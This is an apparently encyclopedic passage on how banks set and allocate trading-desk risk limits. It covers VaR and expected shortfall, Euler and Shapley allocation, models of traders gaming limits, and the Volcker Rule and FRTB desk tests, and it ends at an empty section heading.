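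Straßberger doubts the idea because a "super trader's" own trades change the correlations they are meant to correct for. The simulation avoids this difficulty by having everybody else trade once a day and then stop. It also assumes that traders use their whole limits and act independently. Real traders often use less than their limits, which would leave more of the total idle, and they copy one another, which would leave less. Dresel and colleagues defend the assumption of independence by arguing that customers' orders prompt most trades, but many customers may want to sell on the same day. The assumed 55% success rate, which they acknowledge is high, makes every arrangement look more profitable than it would be.

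The unused limit also provided some margin of safety. The traders alone never lost more than €2.1 million in a day. Dresel and colleagues accept that a bank which uses its whole limit needs separate protection against extreme events.

### How much risk each desk contributes

Banks also want to know how much of the firm's current risk comes from each desk, so they can compare it with the desk's profit. A simple method is to calculate the firm's VaR with and without the desk. In the four-desk example, the firm's VaR falls from $100 million to $81 million if it closes any one desk, so this method attributes $19 million to each. The four figures add up to only $76 million because the method treats every desk as the last to join a firm that the others have already diversified. *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (Tasche, 2007) proves that with-and-without contributions cannot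 add up to more than the total if the risk measure rewards diversification and changes smoothly with the desks' sizes.

Euler contributions, named after the mathematician Leonhard Euler, add up to the firm's VaR. They measure the effect of a small change in a desk's size. If the share desk makes all its positions 1% larger, the firm's VaR rises by about $0.25 million. Dividing by 1% gives a contribution of $25 million. If returns are normally distributed, this equals the desk's own VaR multiplied by its correlation with the firm, or $39.5 million × 0.63.

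The desks' contributions add up to the firm's VaR because that VaR grows in proportion to the firm's positions. If all four desks grow by 1%, the firm's VaR also grows by 1%, or $1 million. For very small changes, the effect of growing all the desks together equals the sum of the effects of growing them one at a time. Each desk adds $0.25 million to the $1 million increase, which corresponds to a contribution of $25 million to the firm's $100 million VaR. The same argument works for desks of different sizes and for any smooth risk measure that doubles when every position doubles.

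Tasche also shows that only Euler contributions always indicate correctly which desks to expand. Suppose the firm expects to earn $10 million on its $100 million of VaR, and the share desk expects to earn $3 million on its contribution of $25 million. The desk's return on risk is 12% and the firm's is 10%, so expanding the desk slightly will raise the firm's return on risk. Expanding it a lot might not, because the desk would make up more of the firm and its correlation with the total would rise.

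A desk's contribution to the firm's VaR can change even when its own positions don't. Suppose the bond desk switches into the bonds of companies whose shares the share desk owns, and the correlation between the two desks rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Each desk's own VaR stays at $39.5 million, but the firm's VaR rises to $109 million and the share desk's contribution rises from $25 million to $31.5 million. If the bank had limited that contribution to $25 million, the bond desk's trades would have put the share desk in breach. *A theory of risk capital* points out that the same contract can add risk at one firm and reduce it at another.

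This makes contributions awkward to use as limits. A trader can check the desk's own VaR before a trade but cannot know what other desks will buy later that day. A limit also has to cover positions the desk does not yet hold, whereas a contribution describes its current ones. Tasche mentions the criticism that Euler allocation does not suit large institutions with decentralised risk management.

### Who gets the diversification benefit?

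Limits on a desk's own VaR are easier to follow, but they give traders no credit for reducing the firm's risk. If the share desk makes a trade that offsets the bond desk's largest position, it uses as much of its limit as it would on an equally volatile trade that duplicates that position. Charges for capital can create the same problem. Yadong Li, who worked on risk models at Barclays, told Risk.net in *A conflict resolution strategy for capital allocation?* (2016) that traders had known of trades that would lower the bank's overall capital requirement but had no incentive to make them, because most of the benefit would go to other desks. Li also said that desks argued for whichever allocation method made their own return on capital look better.

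Cherny and Madan, in *Coherent measurement of factor risks*, describe the setting of desk limits as largely political and examine a proposal to let desks trade limits with one another. They prove that this trading leads to the best portfolio for the firm, whatever limits the desks started with, if the limits apply to each desk's contribution to the firm's risk, but not if they apply to each desk's own risk. When limits apply to contributions, a desk whose positions hedge the rest of the firm needs less of its limit and can sell the remainder.

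That is a good argument for contributions as a guide to incentives, but the result requires desks to know their contributions as everybody trades and to compete fairly in the market for limits. Four desks would hardly form a competitive market. Straßberger expects managers with different information to fight over the limits, and sees no easy way for such a market to account for unknown correlations. Desks would also have reason to fight over the starting limits, since they could sell them.

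A bank can also divide the budget using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. The bank imagines the desks joining one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much risk each adds when it joins. In the four-desk example, a desk adds $39.5 million if it joins first, $21.7 million if second, $19.8 million if third and $19.0 million if last. The average is $25 million, the same as the Euler contribution, because the desks are identical.

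The methods disagree when one desk hedges the others. *Sharpening Shapley Allocation* (Scaringi and Bianchetti, 2025) gives an example with five equally risky desks. Four have pairwise correlations of 0.3, and the fifth has a correlation of −0.3 with each of them. The proportional and Shapley figures in the table come from this example, and the other figures come from the normal-returns formula.

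| Method | Hedging desk's share of firm VaR | Share of each other desk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each desk's own VaR | 40% | 40% | 201% |
| Own VaR, scaled down to the total | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| With and without the desk | −11% | 20% | 68% |
| Euler | −3% | 26% | 100% |
| Shapley | 5% | 24% | 100% |

Scaling every desk down in proportion is simple, but it gives the hedging desk no more credit than the others. The hedging desk's Euler figure is negative because the firm's risk would fall if that desk grew slightly. Its Shapley figure is positive mainly because the desk is added first in a fifth of the possible orders, when it has nothing to hedge.

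Scaringi and Bianchetti prefer the Shapley value as a compromise between accuracy, simplicity and computing time. They regard negative allocations as a practical problem and suggest replacing them with zero or their absolute values, then rescaling the rest. Their concern is reasonable, because it is hard to say what a negative limit would mean. But the negative number is the right one for deciding whether the hedging desk should do slightly more business, and removing the minus sign makes a hedge look like a source of risk.

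They also tested the methods on a realistic trading book with hundreds of thousands of instruments. At the top level, the business with the largest risk of its own had a negligible with-and-without contribution because it offset the others. The assumption that correlations are known proved fragile in this book. For one pair of lower-level desks, the same positions had a correlation of −0.17 using the most recent year of market data and 0.75 using data from a stressed year.

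Shapley allocations are harder to use when a bank divides its budget across several levels. The allocations for a business's desks need not add up to the allocation for the business, because the bank calculates them from different sets of possible orders of adding units. The bank can rescale the desks' figures to match the business's figure, replace the business's figure with the desks' total, or consider only the orders within each business. The last option ignores hedges between desks in different businesses. Euler contributions add up across levels without adjustment, but Scaringi and Bianchetti found that the usual approximations for VaR did not come close to the theoretical Euler values in their trading book.

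Banks have no universally accepted way to allocate capital to desks, according to Risk.net's *Game theory plays well for capital management*. Barclays introduced a variant of the Shapley method for some of its capital measures in 2016, and Li said that disputes over those measures had stopped. But Li helped develop the method, and agreement on it does not show that it gives traders the right incentives.

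### When separate VaRs add up to too little

When returns are normally distributed, the firm's VaR cannot exceed the sum of its desks' VaRs, so desk limits that add up to $100 million keep the firm's VaR within $100 million. This property, called subadditivity, does not hold for VaR in general.

Suppose two desks each hold a $10 million loan with a 4% chance of default, and a default would lose the whole amount. Ignoring interest, each desk's 95% VaR is zero, because the chance of a loss is less than 5%. If the defaults are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96, or 7.84%. That is more than 5%, so the VaR of the two loans together is $10 million. Both desks would comply with a VaR limit of zero while the firm had a VaR of $10 million. Dresel and colleagues point out that traders can create the same problem by selling options that rarely lead to a loss.

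Expected shortfall corrects this. The worst 5% of cases for one loan are the 4% in which it defaults and 1% in which it doesn't, so its 95% expected shortfall is $8 million. For the two loans together it is about $10.3 million, less than the $16 million sum. Expected shortfall is always subadditive, so if desks stay within expected shortfall limits that add up to the firm's limit, the firm's measured risk will stay within that limit too, whatever the shape of the distribution.

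A bank that wants to use its whole limit still needs to know the correlations. If the two borrowers always default together, the expected shortfall of both loans is the full $16 million, and a bank that had allowed for only $10.3 million would have too little room. Expected shortfall is also hard to estimate. Cherny and Madan acknowledge the objection that data on rare losses are already too scarce to estimate VaR well, and that the average loss beyond VaR is even harder to estimate. With 250 days of history, a 97.5% expected shortfall depends on about six days. A desk's Euler contribution is its average loss on those same days, so one unusual day can change it considerably. Yamai and Yoshiba (2002), cited by Tasche, found that estimates of Euler contributions were very volatile for both measures.

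The average also does not show the largest possible loss. There is a 0.16% chance that both independent loans default, in which case the bank loses $20 million, almost twice the expected shortfall.

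## Models and trading records on how traders respond to limits

Traders can obey every limit and still look for positions with risks that the bank's measure misses, and bonuses that depend on profits give them a reason to do so. Most models for dividing a risk budget leave this out by assuming that traders ignore how the bank measures risk.

### A position with no measured risk

Suppose a trader sells protection against a disaster, such as a fall of 15% in a share index within a day. Buyers pay $30,000 a day. Each day there is a 0.1% chance that the disaster happens and the bank has to pay $50 million. Those payouts average $50,000 a day, so the bank loses an average of $20,000 a day. But it makes money on 99.9% of days, so the 99% VaR is zero, and would still be zero if the trader sold a hundred times as much protection.

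The trader has a 78% chance of getting through a year of 250 trading days without a disaster. In such a year, the desk would report a $7.5 million profit, and a 10% bonus would be $750,000.

The 97.5% expected shortfall is about $2 million, because the $50 million loss occurs in one twenty-fifth of the worst 2.5% of cases. The trader can keep that figure constant by selling protection against a rarer event and promising a larger payment. The table ignores the small effect of the premium.

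| Daily chance of the disaster | Bank's loss | 99% VaR | 97.5% expected shortfall | Chance of no disaster in one year | Chance of no disaster in four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $50m | 0 | $2m | 78% | 37% |
| 0.01% | $500m | 0 | $2m | 98% | 90% |
| 0.001% | $5bn | 0 | $2m | 99.8% | 99% |

The average cost to the bank is $50,000 a day in every row. As the disaster becomes rarer, the trader's job becomes safer and the bank's possible loss grows.

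### What a cautious investor does under a VaR limit

A VaR limit can shift losses into the worst cases even when investors dislike risk and bear their own losses. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) modelled an investor who divides money between shares and safe bonds and must keep the probability of ending the period below a set floor small. They assumed a complete market, in which the investor can buy or sell, at a known price, a payment tied to any possible outcome.

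In one of their illustrations, an investor starts with the equivalent of $100 million, and the limit allows at most a 1% chance of having less than $90 million after a year. The investor insures against moderately bad outcomes but leaves the worst 1% uninsured, because protection is most expensive there. By their formula, the investor ends the year with exactly $90 million in about 37% of cases. To pay for the insurance, the investor accepts about 11% less wealth than an investor without a limit would have in all other cases, including the worst 1%. At the edge of that worst 1%, the investor has about $40 million with the limit, compared with about $45 million without it.

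The limit can also encourage gambling during the year. If share prices have fallen and the investor could still finish above or below the floor, the best strategy is to hold more shares than an investor without a limit would, in the hope of getting back to $90 million.

Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the expected loss below the floor instead. The investor then buys some protection against the worst outcomes too, and does better in them than with no limit. In many of their scenarios, losses in the worst cases were two to ten times as large under the VaR limit as under the expected-loss limit, but only 1–10% larger than with no limit. Most of the difference between the two limits therefore comes from the expected-loss limit reducing the worst losses, and only a small part from the VaR limit increasing them.

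Even that harm depends on how prices move. Basak and Shapiro assume no sudden jumps. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* adds them, and in this model the investor buys more complete insurance, which reduces the problem. The effect on the whole market is also uncertain. Basak and Shapiro find that investors with VaR limits make share prices more volatile in falling markets and less volatile in rising ones, whereas Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, find that these investors tend to reduce volatility.

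### Traders who do not bear large losses

The problem is worse if the trader has little to lose personally. Damiano Brigo, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Risk.net in *The danger of ignoring trader behaviour in risk management* that once traders have lost their job and reputation, a bigger loss for the bank matters little to them. *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2017) represents such a trader with an S-shaped utility curve. Utility measures, as a number, how much someone values an outcome. On an S-shaped curve, each extra dollar of loss eventually hurts less than the one before.

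They prove that in many standard market models, neither a VaR limit nor an expected shortfall limit reduces the utility this trader can achieve. The trader chooses a position like those in the table, which gains a moderate amount in nearly every case and loses an enormous amount in a very rare one.

The result for expected shortfall depends on the price of protection. At 97.5%, expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, so a rare loss adds 40 times its average cost to the measure, and an average cost of $50,000 became a measured risk of $2 million. If buyers paid $2 million for the protection, the premium would cancel the measured risk and the trader could sell any amount. Armstrong and Brigo assume a complete market in which the price of protection, as a multiple of its average cost, rises without limit as the disaster becomes more extreme.

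The Black–Scholes model, the standard starting point for pricing options, has this property whenever shares have a different expected return from safe bonds. But the multiple rises slowly. Suppose shares have a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, meaning that their expected return above the safe rate is 0.4 times their yearly volatility. Over one year, the price reaches 40 times the average cost only for protection against a fall of more than nine standard deviations, and a trader would struggle to find a buyer for that protection.

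Real option prices do not have to follow Black–Scholes, so Armstrong and Brigo (2019), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, used market prices for S&P 500 share index options on five days in February 2014, including the gap between buying and selling prices. They searched for portfolios that cost nothing to set up and had zero measured expected shortfall, but could make a profit. A trader could make such a portfolio a thousand times larger without using any of the limit, because its measured expected shortfall would still be zero.

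The researchers found these portfolios on all five days under two models of the index, even when expected shortfall covered only the worst 0.4% of cases. Their search assumed that the trader could buy any quantity at the quoted price. It was also sensitive to small changes, and two runs of the same simulation sometimes produced quite different thresholds. The results depended heavily on the probability model, which weakens the test. This dependence is also a danger for a bank, because a trader who knows that the bank's model understates a particular disaster can sell protection against it. When the researchers assumed normally distributed returns and left out options, a trader could escape a 99% expected shortfall limit only with a Sharpe ratio above 2.67, which they consider unrealistic over a year or less.

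Even traders who bear their own losses can get around these limits. *The Interplay between Utility and Risk in Portfolio Selection* (Baggiani, Herdegen and Khan, 2025) considers an investor who cares only about average profit and borrows to buy a bond that rarely defaults. If default is rare enough, VaR misses it however much the investor borrows. Expected shortfall can also fail if the bond's gains are large enough compared with the loss on default. Whether either limit works depends on which investments the market offers.

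*Can Limited Liability Increase Stability for Banks* (2025) presents a model in which a bank protected from losses by limited liability holds fewer risky assets than one without that protection.

### Which limits work in the models

Armstrong and Brigo show that a bank can restrain traders with S-shaped utility by using a risk measure in which the penalty grows faster than the loss. Suppose the bank limits the average squared loss. With losses in millions of dollars, the average squared loss for the first position in the table is 0.1% × 50², or 2.5. For the other two it is 25 and 250, so a trader can no longer make the loss larger and rarer without using more of the limit. Baggiani and colleagues reach a similar result for entropic risk, which gives exponentially more weight to larger losses. But the bank still has to estimate the chance of the disaster, and if its model puts that chance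 at zero, the average squared loss is also zero.

Another remedy is to check the limit more often. Basak and Shapiro's investor and the trader in Armstrong and Brigo's original model face a limit only on the result at the end of the period, whereas banks usually measure risk at least daily. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) models a trader with S-shaped utility whose limit applies continuously. For someone who trades only shares, a VaR limit then caps the size of the position, just as a $2 million limit allowed about $86 million of shares when daily volatility was 1%. The cap prevents a share trader from imitating the rare-disaster payoff by buying and selling shares, because that would sometimes require an enormous position.

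The result holds only if the Sharpe ratio is below a threshold that does not depend on the size of the limit. For a one-day 99% VaR and an interest rate of zero, the threshold is an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 37, far above anything a trader could expect.

The cap limits the size of the gamble, but the trader still wants to gamble. If shares earn no more than cash on average, the model's trader holds the largest permitted position while losing money and sells everything once far enough ahead. The size of the limit still matters for the bank. In one example where shares had a positive expected return, a cautious manager gained slightly from allowing some trading, but would have preferred none once the expected shortfall limit exceeded about 130% of the trader's starting capital.

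Checking a risk limit frequently does not restrain a trader who can buy and sell any option. When the market moves against the position and measured risk reaches the limit, the trader swaps the option for one with a rarer but larger loss. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the trader can keep doing this without ever exceeding an expected shortfall limit. They suggest stress tests or limits on expected utility for options traders.

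### What traders did under one firm's controls

Garvey and Wu (2008), in *The Effects Of Institutional Risk Control On Trader Behavior*, studied traders who bought and sold shares with a US securities dealer's money. The firm required them to close all positions by the end of each day. It also trained them to accept losses, had a manager watch their trades and employed a psychologist they could consult.

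The study found that the traders held losing positions longer on average than winning ones, and that the difference grew during the day and was largest just before the deadline. Their performance also worsened as the deadline approached. This looks like the behavior of the model's trader, who keeps gambling while behind. The deadline forced the traders to take their losses that day, but many waited until the last moment.

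The firm controlled traders' exit prices more tightly than their trade sizes. Holding times for losing and winning trades differed more when trades were larger, and larger trades were also less profitable. Garvey and Wu conclude that traders take more risk where controls are weaker.

That is plausible, but the pattern has other possible explanations. A large position takes longer to sell, particularly when few people want to buy it, and traders may take larger positions for different kinds of trade. All the traders faced the same deadline, so the study cannot show how they would have behaved without it. The study also covers delays of minutes or hours in selling shares, which is quite different from selling protection against a disaster that may not happen for years.

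Other trading records suggest the opposite. In *How Do Institutional Investors Trade?*, O'Connell and Teo (2004) used custody records, which list large investors' trades, and found that institutions took more risk after gains, whereas an S-shaped utility curve would suggest more risk after losses. But an institution's trades combine the decisions of several people, so they may not show how an individual trader with a bonus behaves.

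Experiments could separate these explanations, but there are few on professional traders under limits. A bank would have to assign different limits or bonus schemes at random, and few managers would agree to that. Even then, a disaster with a daily chance of 0.1% would probably not happen during the experiment. Researchers can give laboratory volunteers a limit and a bonus, but the volunteers do not risk their careers or a bank's capital.

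### Caps, stress limits and deferred pay

Banks use other limits alongside VaR and expected shortfall. A cap of $100 million on the total that a trader can promise to pay would allow the first position in the table and forbid the other two, however unlikely the bank thinks a payout is. A stress limit works only if one of its scenarios includes the disaster that the trader has sold protection against. A scenario in which share prices fall 15% would show the $50 million loss on the first position, but no loss on protection that pays only after a larger fall. A concentration limit stops the trader from selling protection against many events that would probably happen together, such as defaults by several banks in one country. Baggiani and colleagues note that simple caps on borrowing or short selling often solve the problem in their models too.

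Deferred pay works better against disasters that are more likely. If the bank holds back the trader's bonus for four years and cancels it after a large loss, the trader in the first row has only a 37% chance of keeping it. In the last row the chance is still 99%, so the delay hardly changes the incentive. A bank therefore also needs to cap the size of the loss.

Real traders also have less freedom than those in the models. Few buyers would trust a promise to pay $5 billion unless the bank set aside collateral, and the price of protection would fall if a trader tried to sell unlimited amounts. Managers can read the list of contracts and ask why a desk with no measured risk earns money every day. Digital options pay a fixed sum if a price crosses a certain level, and Armstrong and colleagues observe that banks often ask a desk to wind down a large position in them when the price is near that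 level shortly before expiry. Many desks also stay well below their limits, which is hard to reconcile with a trader who always takes as much risk as possible.

The models are more useful for finding weak points in a set of limits than for predicting how much risk traders will take. They give a bank the most reason to worry about desks that sell options or insure against defaults, because these desks can earn steady premiums for covering losses that may not appear in the bank's data. A desk that trades only large companies' shares under a daily VaR limit has much less opportunity to do this. The models assume that the bank knows its positions and measures them honestly, so they don't cover traders who hide trades or banks that understate their own risk.

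## Rules that make the trading desk a regulatory unit

Two sets of rules introduced after the 2007–2009 financial crisis give the trading desk a legal definition. The US Volcker Rule, which bans banks from speculating with their own money, treats a desk's limits as evidence of the desk's purpose. The Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), an international standard for the capital banks must hold against trading losses, tests whether each desk's risk model works.

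Neither rule sets a desk's VaR limit, which the bank still chooses. A desk could use 60% of its limit all year and still fail the FRTB tests because its model understates its risk, and a desk that breached its limit ten times could pass.

### What the Volcker Rule asks of a desk

Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, proposed the ban after the crisis, and Congress included it in the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010. The ban is hard to apply because speculation can look like market-making. A market-maker buys bonds from a client who wants to sell and later sells them to another client. In the meantime, the bank gains or loses as the price moves, as it would if it had bought them as a bet.

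Regulators therefore look at the desk as well as the trade. In the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, *Proprietary Trading and Certain Interests in and Relationships with Covered Funds* (2014) defines a desk as a unit with a well-defined business strategy. Its traders coordinate their trading, book their trades together and work under joint limits, and the bank must organise the desk so that managers can set, monitor and review those limits. A bank subject to the market risk capital rules can instead use the desks it has set up for those rules.

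To qualify for the market-making exemption, a desk must routinely stand ready to buy and sell in both good and bad markets. It must also design its activities not to exceed the "reasonably expected near term demands" of its clients. Another bank with at least $50 billion of trading assets and liabilities does not count as a client unless the desk documents why it should or the two trade anonymously on an exchange. Otherwise, two large banks could each justify a speculative position by pointing to the other's demand.

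A bank can use its internal limits to show that a desk meets the demand test. Suppose a desk's clients usually buy $30 million of a company's bonds in a week, and a pension fund is likely to want another $20 million. A $50 million limit on those bonds would fit that demand, but a $500 million limit would be hard to defend, even if the desk never came close to using it. The limits must cover the size and risk of the desk's positions, the products it uses for hedging, its exposure to particular risks and how long it may hold an instrument.

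If the bank sets and enforces such limits, the Federal Reserve presumes that the desk is serving client demand. It can overturn the presumption if the facts suggest otherwise, after giving the bank notice and normally 30 days to respond.

After a breach, the bank keeps the presumption only if it acts "as promptly as possible" to bring the desk back into compliance. Someone must review and approve any trade that exceeds a limit. To raise a limit, temporarily or permanently, the bank needs a written procedure, an analysis of the reasons and an independent review. These requirements are stricter than the OCC's guidelines for large banks, which leave more room for discussion, but they set no deadline in days and no maximum increase. A bank that loses the presumption has not necessarily broken the law, but it must show in some other way that the desk serves its clients.

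The bank must keep records of every breach and every increase in these limits and give them to the Federal Reserve on request. Banks with at least $20 billion of trading assets and liabilities must also calculate the following for each desk on each trading day, and report them regularly:

- the size and use of each internal limit
- a one-day 99% VaR
- profit and loss, divided by source
- the value of positions
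- the volume of transactions

A desk's limits must include one on VaR unless the bank can show that VaR does not work for that desk. The profit figures separate what the desk made on the day's new trades from what it made on positions it already held. A desk that earns most of its money from overnight price moves looks more like a speculator than one that earns it from the day's client trades, although under the regulation these numbers alone cannot settle whether a desk is speculating. Researchers have since used the reports to study how much of its limits each desk uses.

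Some trading, including trading in US government bonds, is exempt from the client-demand test, but the desks that do it must still report their limits. Hedging has its own exemption. When one desk hedges another's positions, a large bank must generally record at the time which risk it is hedging and which desk is responsible, unless the trade uses a pre-approved instrument and stays within pre-approved limits.

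### The 2019 revision

Regulators added the presumption based on internal limits when they revised the rule in November 2019. They also stopped requiring a desk to be the "smallest discrete" unit of organisation (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2019), so a bank can now use the structure it already has for managing the business. This saves duplicate paperwork but can make a desk's limits less informative. If a bank combines a group that owns $200 million of bonds with one that has sold $180 million of similar bonds short, the combined desk can report a net position of only $20 million.

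The rule had also presumed that positions held for less than 60 days were speculative unless the bank could show otherwise. The revision reversed this, and the rule now presumes that positions held for 60 days or longer are not short-term trading. The change matters less for the largest trading banks, because the market risk capital rules determine which of their positions the ban covers.

The desk definition and the rules on market-making limits had not changed again by August 13, 2026, according to the eCFR.

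### Did the Volcker Rule make trading safer?

In *The Effects of the Volcker Rule on Corporate Bond Trading*, a working paper from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, Allahrakha, Cetina and colleagues (2019) looked for the rule's effects in confidential records that identify each bond dealer. Other bank regulations changed in the same years, so comparing trading before and after the rule would not have isolated its effects. The researchers instead used an exemption for underwriters, the dealers who help a company sell new bonds. An underwriter does not have to meet the market-making standard until the new bonds have been sold to investors. If the same dealer's trading in the same bond changed only after the exemption ended, the Volcker Rule was a more likely cause than, say, a new capital requirement.

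They found no evidence that the rule had made banks' corporate bond trading less risky. Risk, measured as the standard deviation of trading returns, seemed to rise on short-term trades. The estimates suggested lower risk on longer trades, but the change was not statistically significant.

Customers paid 20–45 basis points more ($2,000–$4,500 on a $1 million trade) when a bank bought and resold a bond within 15 minutes or within a day. The banks' share of trading in a bond fell by 6–14 percentage points, and customers appeared to move to non-bank dealers, which are not covered by the Volcker Rule and have no access to the Federal Reserve's emergency loans.

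Defenders of the rule reply that the market as a whole remained easy to trade in. Trebbi and Xiao (2019) compared many measures of liquidity across several kinds of bonds and found no deterioration after the post-crisis reforms, but their data end in December 2014, seven months before banks had to comply fully. Bao, O'Hara and Zhou (2018) found higher trading costs after the rule for bonds that had just lost their investment-grade rating, a point at which many owners want to sell. Allahrakha and colleagues cite both studies.

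These findings can all be true, because bank customers could pay more while the market average barely changes if other dealers take over enough of the business. A defender could even count that shift as a success, since those dealers have no government-insured deposits.

The finding about risk is harder to interpret. The standard deviation of returns on ordinary trades is a poor measure of the risk of a rare, very large loss, which was the main reason for the ban. Banks may also have closed openly speculative desks before the rule took effect, which a comparison of bond dealing would miss. The cost estimate is also open to question, because the rule should have affected trades completed within 15 minutes less than almost any others. The researchers suggest that banks passed their compliance costs on to customers, which is plausible but would be an effect of the paperwork more than of the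 limits on inventory. The study covers only corporate bonds and the version of the rule before 2019, so it cannot show whether the newer presumption has lowered those costs.

### How a desk qualifies for its own model

The FRTB comes from the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors whose standards apply only once national authorities adopt them. It gives banks two ways to calculate the capital they must hold for trading. Under the standardised approach, the bank applies the regulator's formulas to its positions. Under the internal models approach (IMA), it uses its own risk model, which often produces a lower requirement. The supervisor approves use of the model one desk at a time.

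The bank proposes a list of desks, and the supervisor approves it. According to the Basel Committee's *Definition of trading desk*, each desk needs a documented strategy, one or two head traders, and well-defined trading limits that senior managers review at least once a year. The bank must produce daily reports of exposures, limit breaches and its response to them. It can split a desk into smaller units for internal purposes without approval, but the supervisor can decide that the proposed desks are too broad. The bank may not assign traders to several desks just to improve its chances of passing the tests.

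Each desk must then keep passing two tests. The first is backtesting. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* chapter on testing, a desk fails if it has had more than 12 exceptions at 99% confidence, or more than 30 at 97.5%, in the last 12 months. The bank counts exceptions separately for the desk's actual results and for hypothetical results that assume its overnight positions did not change, then uses the larger count. A day with missing data usually counts as an exception.

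A correct model would average 2.5 exceptions at 99% and about six at 97.5% over 250 days, so these thresholds are loose. If exceptions are independent, a correct model would have more than 12 at 99% about once in 500,000 years. But a poor model can also pass. Suppose a desk's results are normally distributed and its model shows only three-quarters of the true VaR. Losses would exceed the model's 99% VaR on about 4% of days, four times as often as they should, yet the desk would pass in about four years out of five.

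The other test, profit-and-loss attribution, checks whether the risk model leaves out something that affects the desk's results. Each day the bank calculates the gain or loss on the desk's positions from the previous evening in two ways, with the pricing system behind the desk's reported profits and with the risk model. For example, a risk model that ignores changes in volatility would produce the wrong gain or loss for an options desk.

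The bank compares 250 days of these pairs in two ways. It ranks the days from worst to best under each system and calculates the correlation between the rankings. It also calculates the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between the two distributions of results. If the pricing system shows a loss of more than $1 million on 45 days and the risk model shows one on 20, the gap at that point is 25 ÷ 250, or 0.10.

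| Zone | Rank correlation | KS statistic | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80 | and below 0.09 | Desk uses the model |
| Amber | Any result that is neither green nor red | | Desk uses the model, but the bank pays a capital surcharge |
| Red | Below 0.70 | or above 0.12 | Desk moves to the standardised approach |

The two measures detect different errors. A model that shows half of every gain and loss ranks the days correctly, so its rank correlation is 1. But if results are normally distributed, its KS statistic would be about 0.16, which is in the red zone. The model from the earlier example, which captures three-quarters of each gain or loss, would have a KS statistic of about 0.07 before sampling noise, so it could pass both tests.

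A desk that fails either test can keep trading under the same internal limits, but the bank's capital requirement changes, and managers may shrink the desk if it no longer earns enough on that capital. A desk in the red zone can use the model again only after it has reached the green zone and met the backtesting standard over the past 12 months. Banks update the results every quarter. At least 10% of a bank's market risk requirement must come from desks that pass, or the whole bank loses permission to use its model. Supervisors can be lenient if extraordinary market stress causes accurate models to fail at many banks.

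### Half of the diversification benefit

Even for desks that pass, the FRTB does not accept all of the diversification that a bank's model shows. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* chapter on calculating capital divides risk into five classes: interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and credit spreads (the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay). The bank calculates its 97.5% expected shortfall for all the classes together, and again for each class separately. For risks that the bank has enough price data to model, the requirement starts from

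0.5 × expected shortfall of all classes together + 0.5 × sum of the classes' separate expected shortfalls.

In the four-desk example, suppose the $39.5 million for each desk and the $100 million for the firm are expected shortfalls, and each desk has a different class of risk. The desks' figures add up to $158 million, so the formula gives 0.5 × $100 million + 0.5 × $158 million, or $129 million. The capital rules therefore recognise only $29 million of the $58 million diversification benefit.

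The cap guards against correlations that rise in a crisis, and the FRTB also requires banks to base expected shortfall on a stressed year. But the cap penalises hedges between risk classes. Suppose a trader owns a company's bonds and shorts its shares as a hedge. If the credit-spread risk and the share risk are $10 million each but only $4 million combined, the formula gives $12 million. Two share desks that offset each other get full credit, because the cap applies between risk classes, not desks.

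A desk that fails its tests loses any offset against passing desks, because the bank adds the standardised requirement for failing desks to the modelled requirement for the others. A failing desk that hedges a passing one can therefore raise the total by more than its own risk would justify. The modelled requirement is also multiplied by at least 1.5, and the multiplier rises if the bank-wide model has too many exceptions.

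These rules let the bank set internal limits using its full estimate of diversification. It could give the four desks limits that add up to $158 million and still hold capital as though their combined risk were $129 million.

### Adoption in late 2026

After several delays, the EU's FRTB capital rules were due to apply in full from January 2027. The European Commission had used its last power to postpone them, according to a Council of the EU document. In June 2026 it instead adopted temporary changes for 2027 to the end of 2029, which would take effect unless the European Parliament or EU governments objected. MLex's *Bank-specific multiplier to offset Basel III rules put forward by EU Commission* (2026) reports that banks could use a multiplier to offset increases in their capital requirements. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026)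 called this a three-year delay, while the European Commission (2026) described "targeted and time-limited measures". The Commission's description is more accurate legally, but the effect on a bank's total capital is close to that of a delay.

The Commission wanted to see how the United States and Britain would apply the standard. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission adopts Delegated Regulation amending market risk requirements* (2026), it expected some major jurisdictions to start after January 2027, and their final rules were still uncertain in June. A text from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority on the legal information service Better Regulation provides for permission to use models desk by desk.

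The desk tests may change. A mid-October workshop covered possible changes to the attribution test, Risk.net reported in *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end* (Wilkes, 2026). Dealers also want EU rules to recognise diversification across asset classes through a new correlation parameter, according to *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026).

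Few banks appear to be seeking approval for their models, though the number is uncertain. Bank of Montreal and UBS, which already operate under the FRTB, chose the standardised approach (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that the EU's temporary relief had done little to encourage the use of models by October. In November, *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that risk managers expected further reform to produce only a small increase, with models used on a limited number of desks.

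A bank that uses the standardised approach for every desk does not need to pass either desk test. It will probably still use its own VaR model to set and monitor desk limits, so many of the desk models the rule was meant to check may be checked only by the bank's own staff and its ordinary supervisors.

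## Regulatory data on how US trading desks use their limits

Large banks report daily figures for their trading desks under the Volcker Rule, and the Federal Reserve can use these to see how close a desk is to its limits. Banks have filed the reports, on Form FR VV-1, since July 2014. The reports are confidential, but Federal Reserve economists have published several studies that use them without naming the banks.

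### What the banks report

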